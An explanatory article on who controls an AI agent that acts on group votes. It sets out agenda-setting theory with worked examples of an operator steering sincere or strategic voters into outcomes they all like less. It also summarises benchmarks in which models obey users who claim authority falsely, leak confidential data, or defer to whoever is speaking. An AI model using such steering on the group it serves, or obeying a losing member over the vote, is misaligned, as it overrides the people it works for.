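# Who Controls an AI Agent That Takes Its Instructions from Collective Votes

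## From many users' votes to one agent's actions

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone, such as writing messages, making payments, booking contractors or filing documents. Most agents take instructions from one person. Some act for a group, such as a residents' association, an investment club or a political movement, that directs the agent by voting. A directive is an instruction that users want the agent to follow, whether they vote on it outright or someone infers it from their votes.

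Suppose three neighbours share an agent that runs their building's accounts. The year ends with a surplus, and they agree to vote on what the agent should do with it. Before they can vote, somebody has to choose the options, describe them and decide the order of the votes. The options and the order of the votes make up the agenda, and whoever decides it is the agenda setter. This might be the company that operates the agent, a neighbour with a proposal or the AI model itself. The neighbours can't tell from their equal votes alone how much of the outcome they control and how much the agenda setter controls. Economists and political scientists have studied this question for decades, mostly for committees, legislatures and referendums.

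### From proposals to a plan

The process starts with a call for options. Someone decides who may propose them, by when, and what a proposal requires, such as a deposit or a minimum number of supporters. If the operator has the model draft options from members' past messages, the model's drafts determine what counts as the members' requests.

Few people will read forty proposals, so a long list then needs to be shortened. A committee, a popularity threshold or software may shorten it. For example, the token holders of Botto, an AI artist, vote on images that software has already selected from a much larger number. Gatekeeping, the power to keep an option from reaching a vote, is hard to detect here because members see only the options that remain.

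Whoever writes the ballot decides whether members vote on "repair the roof" or "spend the entire surplus on the roof", and sets the order if there are several votes. The same person often decides what the agent does if members reject the proposal, and the ballot may not state this default.

Members cast the votes, but an operator usually sets the terms: who counts as a member, how long the vote stays open, how many people must take part and how much each vote weighs. In a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), an online body whose members decide by vote, each member's vote is usually weighted by the number of tokens they hold. An aggregation rule then turns the individual votes or ratings into one group choice, and different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. If members write comments instead of ticking boxes, somebody must translate the comments into votes before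 they can be counted.

Last, the agent has to act. "Repair the roof" does not specify which roofer to hire, at what price, or what to do if the cheapest quote is higher than the surplus, and the neighbours did not vote on these questions. The operator's standing instructions to the model may answer some of them, and the model decides the rest. If it asks the members to decide instead, it writes the question they vote on.

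Software can also take over the voters' part. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform on which each user has an AI agent that joins group deliberations for them. The agent keeps a running memory of the user's views. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges that memory sufficient. It then produces a ranking for the user and may write a candidate statement of its own. A user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, a process that starts with an in-depth interview. In the automatic mode, users need not know about most of the deliberations their agent contributes to. A model then supplies both the options and the votes, and the user's influence depends on what the memory contains.

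### Three voters and three options

The neighbours' surplus shows how an agenda setter can gain control without changing any votes. The neighbours are Dana, Eli and Farah, and their options are to repair the roof (A), put the money in the reserve fund (B), or refund it to the members (C).

| Voter | Likes best | Second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | A (roof) | B (reserve) | C (refund) |
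| Eli | B (reserve) | C (refund) | A (roof) |
| Farah | C (refund) | A (roof) | B (reserve) |

If the neighbours vote on the options in pairs, A beats B by two to one, because Dana and Farah prefer it. B beats C with the votes of Dana and Eli, and C beats A with the votes of Eli and Farah. This pattern is called a majority cycle, and the French mathematician Condorcet described it in 1785. Each neighbour can rank the three options, but the majority votes don't produce a ranking for the group. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three neighbours would prefer another.

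If Farah sets the agenda, she puts A against B first and the winner against C, because she wants the refund. Suppose all three vote sincerely, meaning that in each vote they back the option they like better, without thinking ahead. A beats B, C then beats A, and Farah gets her refund. Dana would start with B against C. B would win and then lose to A, and the agent would call a roofer. Eli would start with A against C and end with the reserve fund. With these preferences and sincere voters, whoever sets the agenda can get their favourite option by saving it for the last vote.

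A strategic voter works out where each vote will lead and votes for the better final outcome. In Farah's agenda, the roof (A) would lose to the refund (C) in the second vote, while the reserve (B) would beat it. The first vote therefore decides between the refund and the reserve. Dana likes the roof best but prefers the reserve to the refund, so she votes for the reserve. Eli does too. The reserve wins both votes, and Farah, who designed the agenda to get her favourite, ends up with the option she likes least. An agenda setter therefore has to know how people will vote as well as what they want.

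Majority cycles do not always occur. There is no cycle if Farah still wants the refund most but now puts the reserve fund second and the roof last. The reserve fund then beats the roof with the votes of Eli and Farah, and beats the refund with those of Dana and Eli. An option that beats every other in a one-to-one majority vote is a Condorcet winner, and sincere voters who compare the options in pairs will choose it whatever order the pairs come in. Reordering therefore no longer helps Farah, but leaving the reserve fund off the ballot does, because the refund beats the roof by two votes to one.

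The default gives her another way to influence the result. Suppose the neighbours vote only on whether to accept the refund. Dana and Eli reject it if unspent money would otherwise go to the reserve fund, but Eli and Farah accept it if the money would otherwise go to the roof. Both results hold under either version of Farah's ranking. The same proposal fails in one case and passes in the other because somebody, possibly long ago, wrote a different standing instruction for unspent money.

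### Gaitana

The Gaitana project set out most of these steps in public. Gaitana, an AI avatar, stood in Colombia's congressional elections of 8 March 2026 for seats reserved for Indigenous communities. According to Lozada and Chandran's *An AI avatar is running to represent Indigenous voters in Colombia*, Carlos Redondo and other members of the Zenú community created it. Colombian law requires human candidates, so Redondo ran for the Senate and Alba Rincón, a sociologist from the Emberá Katío people, ran for the House of Representatives. The ballot listed them as "IA", the Spanish acronym for artificial intelligence. Redondo said that, if elected, they would defer to the platform on all legislative matters.

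Ynetnews' *AI enters politics* describes how Gaitana would handle a 200-page bill. It would turn the bill into five infographics and share them with a community of more than 10,000 people, who would respond with their opinions. Gaitana would then sort the responses into "yes" and "no" and count them, and whichever side had more than 50% would determine the vote in Congress. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race* gives the same threshold but has members answer yes or no themselves. The difference matters when a member has a mixed opinion. If Gaitana sorts the responses and a member writes that the bill is fine except for the chapter on fishing, that member's vote depends on how the software classifies the comment.

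In both versions the infographics probably matter more than the count. Few members would read the 200 pages behind them, so whoever chose the facts for the five pictures would decide what most people were voting on. The avatar also presented itself as an environmentalist and an animal rights advocate, as NDTV's *Meet Gaitana, Blue-Coloured AI Bot Running For A Seat In Colombian Parliament* reported. Members voting on a mining bill, for example, would have had their summary from a system with a declared position.

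The founders described the system somewhat differently. In *‘Gaitana IA’*, Acosta (2026) quotes the co-founder Natalia Aase calling it "participatory AI" rather than generative AI, because it organises what users provide, using a blockchain for transparency. Aase called it a consensus tool and said the team had modelled it on how their community already works, with men, women and young people discussing a topic around tables. But if no generative model turns a bill into infographics, a person does, and that person sets the agenda. Accounts of the last step also differ. Redondo spoke of deferring to the platform, while Acosta reports that once an initiative reached consensus, the people in the seats would decide the direction of the proposed laws.

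It is also unclear what counted as consensus. Aase told Acosta that at least 100 people must approve a decision, and argued that nobody can manipulate a hundred people without knowing who they are. A hundred is about one per cent of the reported 10,000 users, whereas a majority would be more than 5,000. The two rules might be compatible, for instance if a hundred approvals brought a proposal to a full vote, but Aase presented the hundred as the condition for the decision itself. Aase's argument holds for bribery and threats, which have to reach voters one at a time, but not for a slanted summary, which reaches all hundred at once. Redondo acknowledged that the system still needed work on data security and on aggregating diverse opinions.

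Gaitana won no seat. It received fewer than 3,000 votes, under 2% of the total for the Indigenous seat. As a result, no bill went through the procedure in Congress, and the open questions about it were not resolved.

### Models with one user in mind

Even after a fair ballot and an honest count, a model still has to follow the resulting directive while individual members keep talking to it. Current models have little preparation for this. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace the problem to how developers train them. The usual message format has a single "user" role, so when several people address the agent, their messages all go into that role with name labels attached. Training on human feedback then typically reduces everyone's preferences to a single score. Neither the format nor the training gives the model a separate representation of what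 each person wants or whose instructions count.

Yang and colleagues write the task of an agent with N users as choosing the action *a* that makes the sum

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

as large as possible, within whatever rules apply. Here Uᵢ(a) measures how well the action serves user *i*, and wᵢ is the priority that user gets. The agent does not work out the weights. They come from outside, and so do the rules on which actions are permissible, which means that somebody other than the users may be setting both.

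The team tested 26 models on three kinds of office task with simulated users. In the first, people of different rank gave the agent conflicting instructions, and it had to list which ones it accepted and then carry them out. For example, a chief executive ordered a halt to the development of a new model, while an engineer wanted to carry on and post updates on a personal blog. In the second, the agent had to guard confidential data, such as salaries, against colleagues who claimed authorisation they did not have. In the third, it arranged a meeting among people who revealed their availability bit by bit.

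Conflict between users made nearly all the models worse at carrying out instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% when the instructions were compatible to 62% when they clashed. Stronger models lost less, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling from 94.2% to 86.8% and GLM-5.3, the best overall, from 94.2% to 91.2%. Confidentiality tended to weaken over long conversations. The best result on scheduling was 80.1%. Scores for choosing the right instructions (out of 100, with penalties both for obeying an invalid instruction and for refusing a valid one) varied widely between releases from the same company. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 57.1, GPT-5.4 74.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.9. An operator who switches the group's agent to another model may therefore change whose instructions prevail without a vote.

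In these tests, the researchers fixed in advance who outranked whom and left ways of combining preferences, such as voting, for later work. The figures therefore do not measure how often an agent would depart from a majority decision. They are still relevant to whether a model follows a stated priority rule when users' requests conflict, and "follow the last vote" is such a rule. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model without a clear rule may favour users who word their requests assertively or speak most often. They also tried writing the policy into the prompt and filtering requests before the model saw them, but the effects varied enough that they warn against relying on either.

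Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, find that agent software and benchmarks are also built around a single user. They study an agent that represents one person against an outsider, such as a buyer haggling over a used car, and connect some of its failures to a habit of deferring to whoever is speaking, which training on human feedback instils. They did not test groups, but if the habit carries over, an agent could defer to a member who lost the vote and is now talking to it, rather than follow the directive the group passed a month earlier.

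### Why groups want a vote anyway

Without a vote, the developer or operator decides alone. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that a small number of people centrally make most of the consequential choices about AI systems, while the effects fall on society at large. They argue for collective input at every stage, from whether to build a system for a given use, through the choice of data and training objectives, to its behaviour once it is running. A group that votes on its agent's directives acts at the last of these stages, after most of the earlier choices have been made.

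Bachmann and colleagues model an AI system as a social choice function, a rule that takes in people's preferences and returns one outcome. The system *f* receives a request X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of *n* stakeholders, and produces Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ). In voting theory, a function that always returns voter 1's favourite outcome is dictatorial. Many current AI systems ignore stakeholders' preferences or have no way of receiving them, which Bachmann and colleagues say one may see as "an even more extreme form of dictatorship", since not even one voter gets a say. Requiring equal treatment is not enough to fix this, because a system that ignores everyone also treats everyone equally. They propose a more informative test, which is to run the system with and without the group's input and see whether the stakeholders would have preferred the result without it.

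Even when someone else writes the ballot, a majority can refuse what is proposed. How much that power matters depends on what happens by default after a refusal. Bachmann and colleagues also leave the company that controls the system out of their model's list of stakeholders, because it ultimately decides what *f* is. They want the rules of participation, such as how much weight each group's preferences get, to come from a democratic process too, perhaps a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone would then have to set that council's agenda.

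## Majority cycles and the order of the votes

Dana, Eli and Farah's preferences over the roof, the reserve fund and the refund form a majority cycle, so whoever orders the votes can pick any of the three. If everyone votes sincerely, a cycle also lets the agenda setter pass an option that would lose unanimously in a direct vote against another. Suppose the company that operates the neighbours' agent offers to pay out the refund minus a fee. All three neighbours rank this just below the full refund. Their preferences then match an example in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), and the table uses the same letters as that example.

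| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | z (full refund) | w (refund minus fee) | x (roof) | y (reserve) |
| Dana | x (roof) | y (reserve) | z (full refund) | w (refund minus fee) |
| Eli | y (reserve) | z (full refund) | w (refund minus fee) | x (roof) |

The agent's standing instruction is to refund unspent money, so z is the default. The operator sets the agenda, and whatever wins a vote becomes the new default.

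The operator first proposes the reserve fund (y) against the full refund (z). Dana and Eli prefer the reserve fund, so it passes. The operator then proposes the roof (x) against the reserve fund, and Dana and Farah vote the roof through. Last, the operator proposes the refund minus its fee (w) against the roof. Eli and Farah vote for it, the operator closes the voting, and the agent pays out the refund and collects the fee.

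All three neighbours prefer z, the full refund they had before the first vote, to w. Economists call an outcome Pareto-dominated if some other outcome is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. Counting only the neighbours, z Pareto-dominates w. The operator could never have won a direct vote for w against z. It also needs the power to stop the voting, because a fourth vote, between z and w, would restore the full refund unanimously.

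### Dividing a hundred hours

When the group is dividing something up, the agenda setter doesn't need such a particular set of preferences. Suppose three users share 100 hours of an agent's time each month. The agenda setter has no vote but may propose new divisions, including ones that give hours to the agenda setter. Each user wants as many hours as possible and votes sincerely.

| Division | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Agenda setter | Who votes for it |
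|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 35 | 35 | 0 | 30 | Users 1 and 2 |
| Second | 40 | 0 | 5 | 55 | Users 1 and 3 |
| Third | 0 | 5 | 10 | 85 | Users 2 and 3 |
| Fourth | 1 | 6 | 0 | 93 | Users 1 and 2 |
| Fifth | 2 | 0 | 1 | 97 | Users 1 and 3 |

Two of the three users gain in every vote, yet after five votes the three have 3 hours left between them. Each proposal takes all of one user's hours, gives a few to the other two users and the rest to the agenda setter. In the first vote, user 3 loses 40 hours; users 1 and 2 get 5 each and the agenda setter gets 30. A user who lost everything in one vote can be won over with a few hours in the next. User 2, for example, has nothing after the second vote and supports the third proposal in return for 5 hours.

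The agenda setter can get at most 97 hours from this default if time is divided into whole hours. To get 98, the last proposal would have to give two users one hour each. Both would have to gain from it, so both must have had nothing under the previous division, and no majority would have voted for that division. If the agent's time can be divided into minutes, the agenda setter can get closer to 100 hours.

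Starting from an equal split wouldn't protect the users. Any division that gives a user something can lose to one that takes from that user and gives more to the other two. Since the division can always change again, the users' main weakness is that none of them may propose one. If they could propose the original division, it would beat the final one by three votes to none.

### Why a single scale is safer

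Some questions don't produce cycles. Suppose the neighbours vote on how much their agent may spend each month without asking. Dana wants a limit of €100, Eli €300 and Farah €800, and each of them likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. These preferences are called single-peaked because a graph of how much a voter likes each limit has one peak.

A €300 limit beats any higher limit with the votes of Dana and Eli, and any lower one with the votes of Eli and Farah. The economist Duncan Black published the general result in 1948. If the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked on one scale, the favourite of the median voter, who has equally many voters on either side, beats every other option. It is therefore a Condorcet winner, and reordering the votes can't defeat it.

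The preferences over the roof, the reserve fund and the refund don't fit on such a scale. A voter with a single peak never ranks the middle of three options last, but whichever option goes in the middle here, one neighbour ranks it last. Preferences can lack a single peak even when the options are numbers. Farah might prefer a spending limit high enough for serious repairs, then no spending, then a small limit. If Dana prefers no spending, then a small limit, then a high one, and Eli prefers a small limit, then a high one, then no spending, the majority votes form a cycle again.

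### Two scales at once

Single-peaked preferences also no longer rule out majority cycles once a proposal covers two things. Suppose the neighbours set the hours their agent spends each month on the building and on correspondence. Dana's favourite plan is 50 hours on the building and 10 on correspondence, Eli's is 90 and 10, and Farah's is 50 and 40. Each prefers plans closer to their favourite, measured in a straight line on a graph with one axis for each task.

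Taken separately, the median favourites are 50 hours and 10 hours, which is Dana's plan. But Eli and Farah both prefer 60 and 20. This more central plan can also be outvoted, and an operator who bills by the hour can find a plan that beats it. The table shows how far each plan is from each neighbour's favourite, so a lower number is better.

| Hours on building and correspondence | Dana | Eli | Farah | Who votes for it |
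|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 20 (default) | 14.1 | 31.6 | 22.4 | |
| 60 and 1 | 13.5 | 31.3 | 40.3 | Dana and Eli |
| 90 and 41 | 50.6 | 31.0 | 40.0 | Eli and Farah |
| 11 and 41 | 49.8 | 84.9 | 39.0 | Dana and Farah |
| 80 and 45 | 46.1 | 36.4 | 30.4 | All three |

Four votes raise the total from 80 billable hours to 125. The last vote is unanimous, although all three neighbours prefer the original plan.

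In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when a plan can survive every possible challenge. If the number of voters is odd and no two have the same favourite, an unbeatable plan must be one voter's favourite, and the others must form pairs who want to move away from it in exactly opposite directions. If one member of a pair wants more hours on the building and fewer on correspondence, the other must want the reverse, in the same proportion. Any change that pleases one of them then displeases the other, and the voter who likes the plan best breaks the tie in the plan's favour.

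Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, show that when voters prefer plans closer to their favourites, a plan is unbeaten exactly when every median line passes through it. A median line is any line across the graph with no more than half of the voters' favourites on either side. The condition is fragile because if one voter's favourite shifts slightly to the side, it no longer balances the favourite opposite. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, also treats as rare the arrangements that satisfy the condition, such as favourites placed symmetrically around a centre.

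### McKelvey's and Schofield's theorems

The political scientist Richard McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied simple majority votes among voters who judge plans by distance on two or more scales. He proved that when the symmetry fails and every plan can be beaten by another, a finite series of proposals leads from any plan to any other, with each proposal beating the one before it. The series can end at the agenda setter's favourite, however extreme, or at a plan that every voter likes less than the starting point.

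In the proof, the agenda setter leads the voters to an extreme plan through a series of votes, then jumps back. For any median line that does not pass through the current plan, the voters on the line and beyond it are a majority. They prefer any plan directly between the current one and its mirror image across the line, so the agenda setter proposes a plan just short of the mirror image. When the median lines don't all meet in one point, the agenda setter can always find a line that makes the new plan more extreme than the last, and can repeat the move as often as necessary. Once the current plan is extreme enough, the plan the agenda setter wants looks moderate to a majority, who vote for it. In the neighbours' case, the first three votes lead outwards and the fourth makes the jump. In *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, a memoir of his colleague, Palfrey points out that a clever agenda setter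 could use the proof as a recipe, because it constructs the path instead of only showing that one exists.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) drops the strong assumption that voters judge options by distance. It requires only that preferences change without sudden jumps and that no two voters' preferences coincide in any small region. Virtually all options then belong to one cycle, except under extremely restrictive conditions. Similar results hold for other rules under which exactly one side wins however the voters split into two camps. Voting weighted by tokens, as in many DAOs, meets this condition if ties are impossible, although a member with more than half the tokens decides alone. A two-thirds requirement does not meet it, since neither camp wins a 60–40 split.

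McKelvey's paths can include large jumps, such as the neighbours' cut in building hours from 90 to 11. In 1978, Norman Schofield showed that if preferences are smooth and the options vary on enough scales, majorities will generally support a path of arbitrarily small steps. A group that would reject any drastic proposal could therefore still drift a long way.

Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, summed up these theorems as showing that majority cycles are "both generic and pervasive". That claim applies to options that vary continuously on several scales, so a vote on four fixed proposals won't necessarily contain a cycle. Even with fixed proposals, Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, shows that if a fixed number of voters, three or more, rank the options at random, the chance of a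 Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of options grows. Real preferences, however, are seldom random.

### What an agenda setter would need

The theorems show that paths exist, but not that anyone finds them or that a group would sit through the votes. Feld and colleagues list what the agenda setter needs, and note that McKelvey recognised most of these requirements himself. The agenda setter has to know every voter's preferences. Voters must notice tiny differences and act on them, as Eli does when he supports a plan that reduces his distance from 31.6 to 31.3. They must also vote sincerely, either because each new proposal comes as a surprise or because they don't think ahead. The agenda setter must also be free to choose the order of the votes and to propose as many options as the path requires, however different from each other.

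An AI agent's operator may meet some of these conditions more easily than a committee chair can. On the Habermolt platform, for example, software ranks the options for each user, and anyone with access to the rankings would have much of the information that a chair has to guess. Software that votes for people might also vote on differences too small for those people to care about. But neither helps an operator who can hold only one vote a month.

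The length of the path depends on how far the voters are from having an unbeaten plan. Feld and colleagues measure this with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If there is an unbeaten plan, the yolk is that point and no agenda can lead further away from it. Otherwise, each vote can move the group away from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. The neighbours' yolk is centred on the plan of 60 and 20 and has a radius of 10, so no vote can increase the distance from the centre by more than 20. The three outward votes reach distances of 19, about 37 and about 53.

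Moving inwards is much easier, because the agenda setter needs at most two votes to reach any plan closer to the centre than the default, whatever the size of the yolk. A moderate agenda setter can therefore steer a group easily, while an extreme one may need an impractically long series of proposals that swing from one side to the other. Feld and colleagues expected the yolk to be small relative to the spread of opinion in most groups, especially large ones. If they are right, the three neighbours are more exposed to agenda control than an association with hundreds of members.

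Limiting how far each proposal may differ from the default slows the outward movement further. Feld and colleagues give an example with a yolk of radius 1 and a limit of 6. At a distance of 2 from the centre, one vote can add the full 2 units. At a distance of 10 it can add about 0.6, and at 30 only 0.2. They thought such a limit would eventually stop the outward movement with two scales, but they did not try to prove it and did not expect the same with three or more.

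The default option can matter more than the order of the votes. In an example from Fiorina and Shepsle, four voters choose among five options, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. Four of the options form a majority cycle, and every voter ranks the fifth in third place. The fifth option ties two to two with each of the others. If it is the default, no proposal can replace it and the agenda setter is powerless. If the default is one of the other four, the agenda setter can lead the group around the cycle indefinitely, and the group will never reach the fifth.

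Fiorina and Shepsle also rejected some colleagues' conclusion that politics has no regularities because "anything can happen" under majority rule. They recommended looking at the institutions that surround the vote. For a group with an AI agent, those would include the rules on who may propose, how often, and when voting ends.

### A flying club chooses its aircraft

The economists Charles Plott and Michael Levine had a chance to try agenda setting on a real group, a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to keep for its members, and of which types. They belonged to the club, had their own preferences about the fleet, and had an opportunity to shape the agenda, as they recount in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine 1978). Earlier discussions had reduced the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, about which members held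 strong and conflicting opinions. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote.

A club can't vote on a few hundred possible fleets in pairs at one meeting, so the agenda has to divide them into sets, for instance by asking first how many aircraft the club wants and then which types. This gives the agenda setter a kind of influence that McKelvey's theorem doesn't cover, because members have to choose between sets before they know which fleet will be selected from each.

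The neighbours' four options show how much the division can matter. Suppose the neighbours first vote between two pairs of options, each choosing the pair that contains their favourite, and then vote between the two options in the winning pair.

- If the first question is whether to pay the money out, with or without the fee, or keep it for the building, Dana and Eli vote to keep it. The roof then beats the reserve fund.
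- If the first vote sets the full refund and the roof against the other two options, Dana and Farah choose the first pair, and the refund then beats the roof.
- If it sets the full refund and the reserve fund against the other two, Eli and Farah choose the first pair, and the reserve fund wins.

"Pay it out or keep it?" seems the most natural of the three questions, and it leads to Eli's least favourite option. Eli could avoid this by voting against the pair that contains the roof, and then the neighbours would get the full refund. The result therefore depends on whether Eli judges each pair by its best option or its worst, and someone else might judge by the average. Plott and Levine treated the rule each person uses as random. Their model gives the probability of each vote, so an agenda setter can look for the sequence of votes most likely to produce a particular result.

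A single meeting is weak evidence that the agenda affected the outcome, since the club might have chosen the same fleet anyway. Plott and Levine therefore followed the meeting with laboratory experiments, and concluded that the club's decision was no accident. They limited their claim to "a range of circumstances" in which controlling the agenda alone seems enough to control the decision. They did not know where that range ended or exactly which principles produced the influence, and they called their results a first step.

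Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* reports a later laboratory experiment in which committees voted on a known series of separate yes-or-no proposals. Members traded votes, which favoured the early proposals, and chairs who could choose the order arranged it to their own advantage. The other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did. A neighbour who sets the agenda could also keep the others' goodwill by returning their support. An operator without a vote can't do this, so the other members might be less forgiving.

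## When voters look ahead and the agenda setter adapts

The operator collected its fee because the neighbours voted sincerely. When Farah tried to win her refund by ordering the votes, Dana and Eli worked out where her agenda led and voted strategically to defeat it. Strategic voting also stops the operator if it has to announce a series of head-to-head votes in advance, but often gives no protection if the operator can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote.

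The operator's own ranking now matters. Suppose it earns most from the refund minus its fee (w), takes a commission if the agent hires a roofer (x), charges a little for managing the reserve fund (y) and earns nothing from the full refund (z), which is still the default. The neighbours' preferences are the same as before and produce these majorities:

| Vote | Winner | Who votes for the winner |
|---|---|---|
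| Reserve (y) or full refund (z) | Reserve | Dana and Eli |
| Roof (x) or reserve (y) | Roof | Dana and Farah |
| Refund minus fee (w) or roof (x) | Refund minus fee | Eli and Farah |
| Full refund (z) or roof (x) | Full refund | Eli and Farah |
| Reserve (y) or refund minus fee (w) | Reserve | Dana and Eli |
| Full refund (z) or refund minus fee (w) | Full refund | All three |

### An agenda announced in advance

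Suppose the operator announces the order that worked on sincere voters: the reserve fund, then the roof, then the refund minus the fee, each against the winner of the previous vote. Strategic voters start with the last vote and reason back to the first, a method called backward induction. In the last vote, the refund minus the fee can beat the roof but not the reserve fund, so helping the roof win the second vote helps the operator collect its fee. Dana likes the roof best, but she likes paying the fee least, so she votes against the roof, and so does Eli. The money stays in the reserve fund, which won the first vote.

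The operator can do better by announcing the roof first and the reserve fund second. In the second vote, the reserve fund would lose to the roof but beat the full refund, so the first vote in effect decides between the roof and the reserve fund. The roof, the operator's second choice, wins with the votes of Dana and Farah. Farah would rather have the full refund, but it would lose the second vote, and she likes the reserve fund least.

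It can't get its first choice this way. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast worked out the limit in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981; journal version 1984). With strategic voters, an announced series of such votes can lead only to an option that beats the default, or that beats something that beats the default. The roof qualifies because it beats the reserve fund, which beats the full refund. The refund minus the fee does not, because it beats only the roof, and the roof loses to the full refund. In this theory's terms, the full refund "covers" the refund minus the fee because it beats that option and everything that option beats.

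The two-step limit protects the group because any two majorities share at least one voter. Dana is in both the majority that prefers the reserve fund to the full refund and the majority that prefers the roof to the reserve fund, so she must prefer the roof to the full refund. The group therefore can't end up with an option that everyone likes less than the default. With three steps, there may be no voter who belongs to all three majorities, which is how the sincere neighbours came to pay a fee that none of them wanted.

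The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers, which here means every option except the refund minus the fee. Feld, Grofman and colleagues (1987), in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*, cite research suggesting that most reasonable voting procedures produce an outcome in this set. They show that when voters judge plans by distance on two scales, the set lies within 3.7 yolk radii of the yolk's centre. In a large association with a small yolk, the outcome should therefore be close to the middle of members' opinions. But if three voters' favourites form an equilateral triangle, the uncovered set is the entire triangle. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, found that strategic voters may be unable to reach some parts of the uncovered set.

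From a particular default, an announced agenda can also lead outside the uncovered set. In the neighbours' vote on monthly hours, the default is 60 hours on the building and 20 on correspondence. The operator announces a vote on 90 and 41, followed by one on 60 and 1. In the second vote, 60 and 1 would lose to 90 and 41 but beat the default. The first vote is therefore a choice between 90 and 41 and 60 and 1, and Eli and Farah choose the former. The operator bills 131 hours instead of 80, although only Eli prefers the new plan to the default, and only slightly.

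### Other kinds of agenda

In all these examples, each proposal goes up against the winner of the previous vote, a format called an amendment agenda. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, objected that real committees and legislatures, notably the US Congress, often use other types of agenda. When they allowed for every type that common parliamentary practice permits, the agenda had more influence on the outcome, even with strategic voters. They also proved some limits on that influence.

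A successive agenda shows how much the format can matter. Members vote yes or no on one option at a time, and the first option to win a majority ends the voting. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) calls this format "Euro-Latin" and the amendment format "Anglo-American". Suppose the operator announces votes on the refund minus the fee, then the roof, then the reserve fund, with the full refund as the default if all three fail.

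In a third vote, the reserve fund would beat the full refund. The second vote would therefore be between the roof and the reserve fund, and the roof would pass. That makes the first vote a choice between the refund minus the fee and the roof. Eli and Farah choose the refund minus the fee, and the voting ends there. All three neighbours have reasoned correctly, but they end up with an option that all three like less than the default.

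Ali and colleagues trace the general result to Nicholas Miller's 1977 work. If a chain of any length, made up of majority votes, leads from the default to an option, the agenda setter can reach that option by announcing the chain in reverse as a successive agenda. The two-step limit applies only to amendment agendas, so an operator who may choose the format as well as the options can avoid it.

### Choosing each proposal after the last vote

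The operator of an AI agent can wait for the result of one vote before deciding what to propose in the next, rather than announcing an agenda in advance. Ali and colleagues call this real-time agenda control and study it under the amendment format with a fixed number of votes. In their model, the agenda setter and the voters know each other's preferences, and all look ahead.

The operator can fit each proposal to the current default, but it can't commit to later proposals. The neighbours know that it will always propose whatever suits it best at the time, so they will ignore any threat or promise it would not want to carry out. It was therefore not obvious in advance whether an agenda setter would gain or lose overall from being able to adapt.

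The solution uses what Ali and colleagues call the agenda setter's favourite improvement, written φ(*p*). For any default *p*, this is the option the agenda setter likes best among *p* and the options a majority prefers to *p*. Only the reserve fund beats the full refund, so φ(z) = y. Only the roof beats the reserve fund, so φ(y) = x. Both refunds beat the roof, and the operator prefers the one with the fee, so φ(x) = w. The operator can't improve on w, so φ(w) = w.

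With one vote left, the operator proposes its favourite improvement and a majority accepts. Everyone can predict this, so they know where each default would lead. From that they can work out where each default leads with two votes left, and so on. With *T* votes left, the outcome is φ applied *T* times to the current default.

| Current default | Outcome with one vote left | With two left | With three left |
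|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund (z) | Reserve (y) | Roof (x) | Refund minus fee (w) |
| Reserve (y) | Roof (x) | Refund minus fee (w) | Refund minus fee (w) |
| Roof (x) | Refund minus fee (w) | Refund minus fee (w) | Refund minus fee (w) |
| Refund minus fee (w) | Refund minus fee (w) | Refund minus fee (w) | Refund minus fee (w) |

Suppose there are three votes, and the operator starts by proposing the reserve fund against the full refund. If the proposal passes, the reserve fund is the default with two votes left, which leads to the refund minus the fee. If it fails, the full refund is the default, which leads to the roof. The neighbours are therefore choosing between these two outcomes. Eli and Farah prefer the refund minus the fee, so they vote for the reserve fund, even though the reserve fund is Farah's least favourite of the four options.

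The operator then proposes the roof against the reserve fund. If the roof passes, the refund minus the fee will beat it in the last vote. If the roof fails, the operator will propose it again in the last vote and win. The voters are therefore still choosing between the refund minus the fee and the roof as the final outcome. Eli and Farah vote for the roof, while Dana votes against it, although it is her favourite. In the third and last vote, Eli and Farah approve the refund minus the fee.

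The sincere neighbours passed the same three proposals, but a different pair supported each one. If everyone looks ahead, Eli and Farah support all three.

All three neighbours would be better off if they rejected every proposal and kept the full refund. But in the last vote the operator would propose the reserve fund, which Dana and Eli both prefer to the full refund. The plan fails unless Dana and Eli can bind themselves to refuse it, and the others know this from the start. Ali and colleagues leave open how much voters could limit the agenda setter's power by forming blocs.

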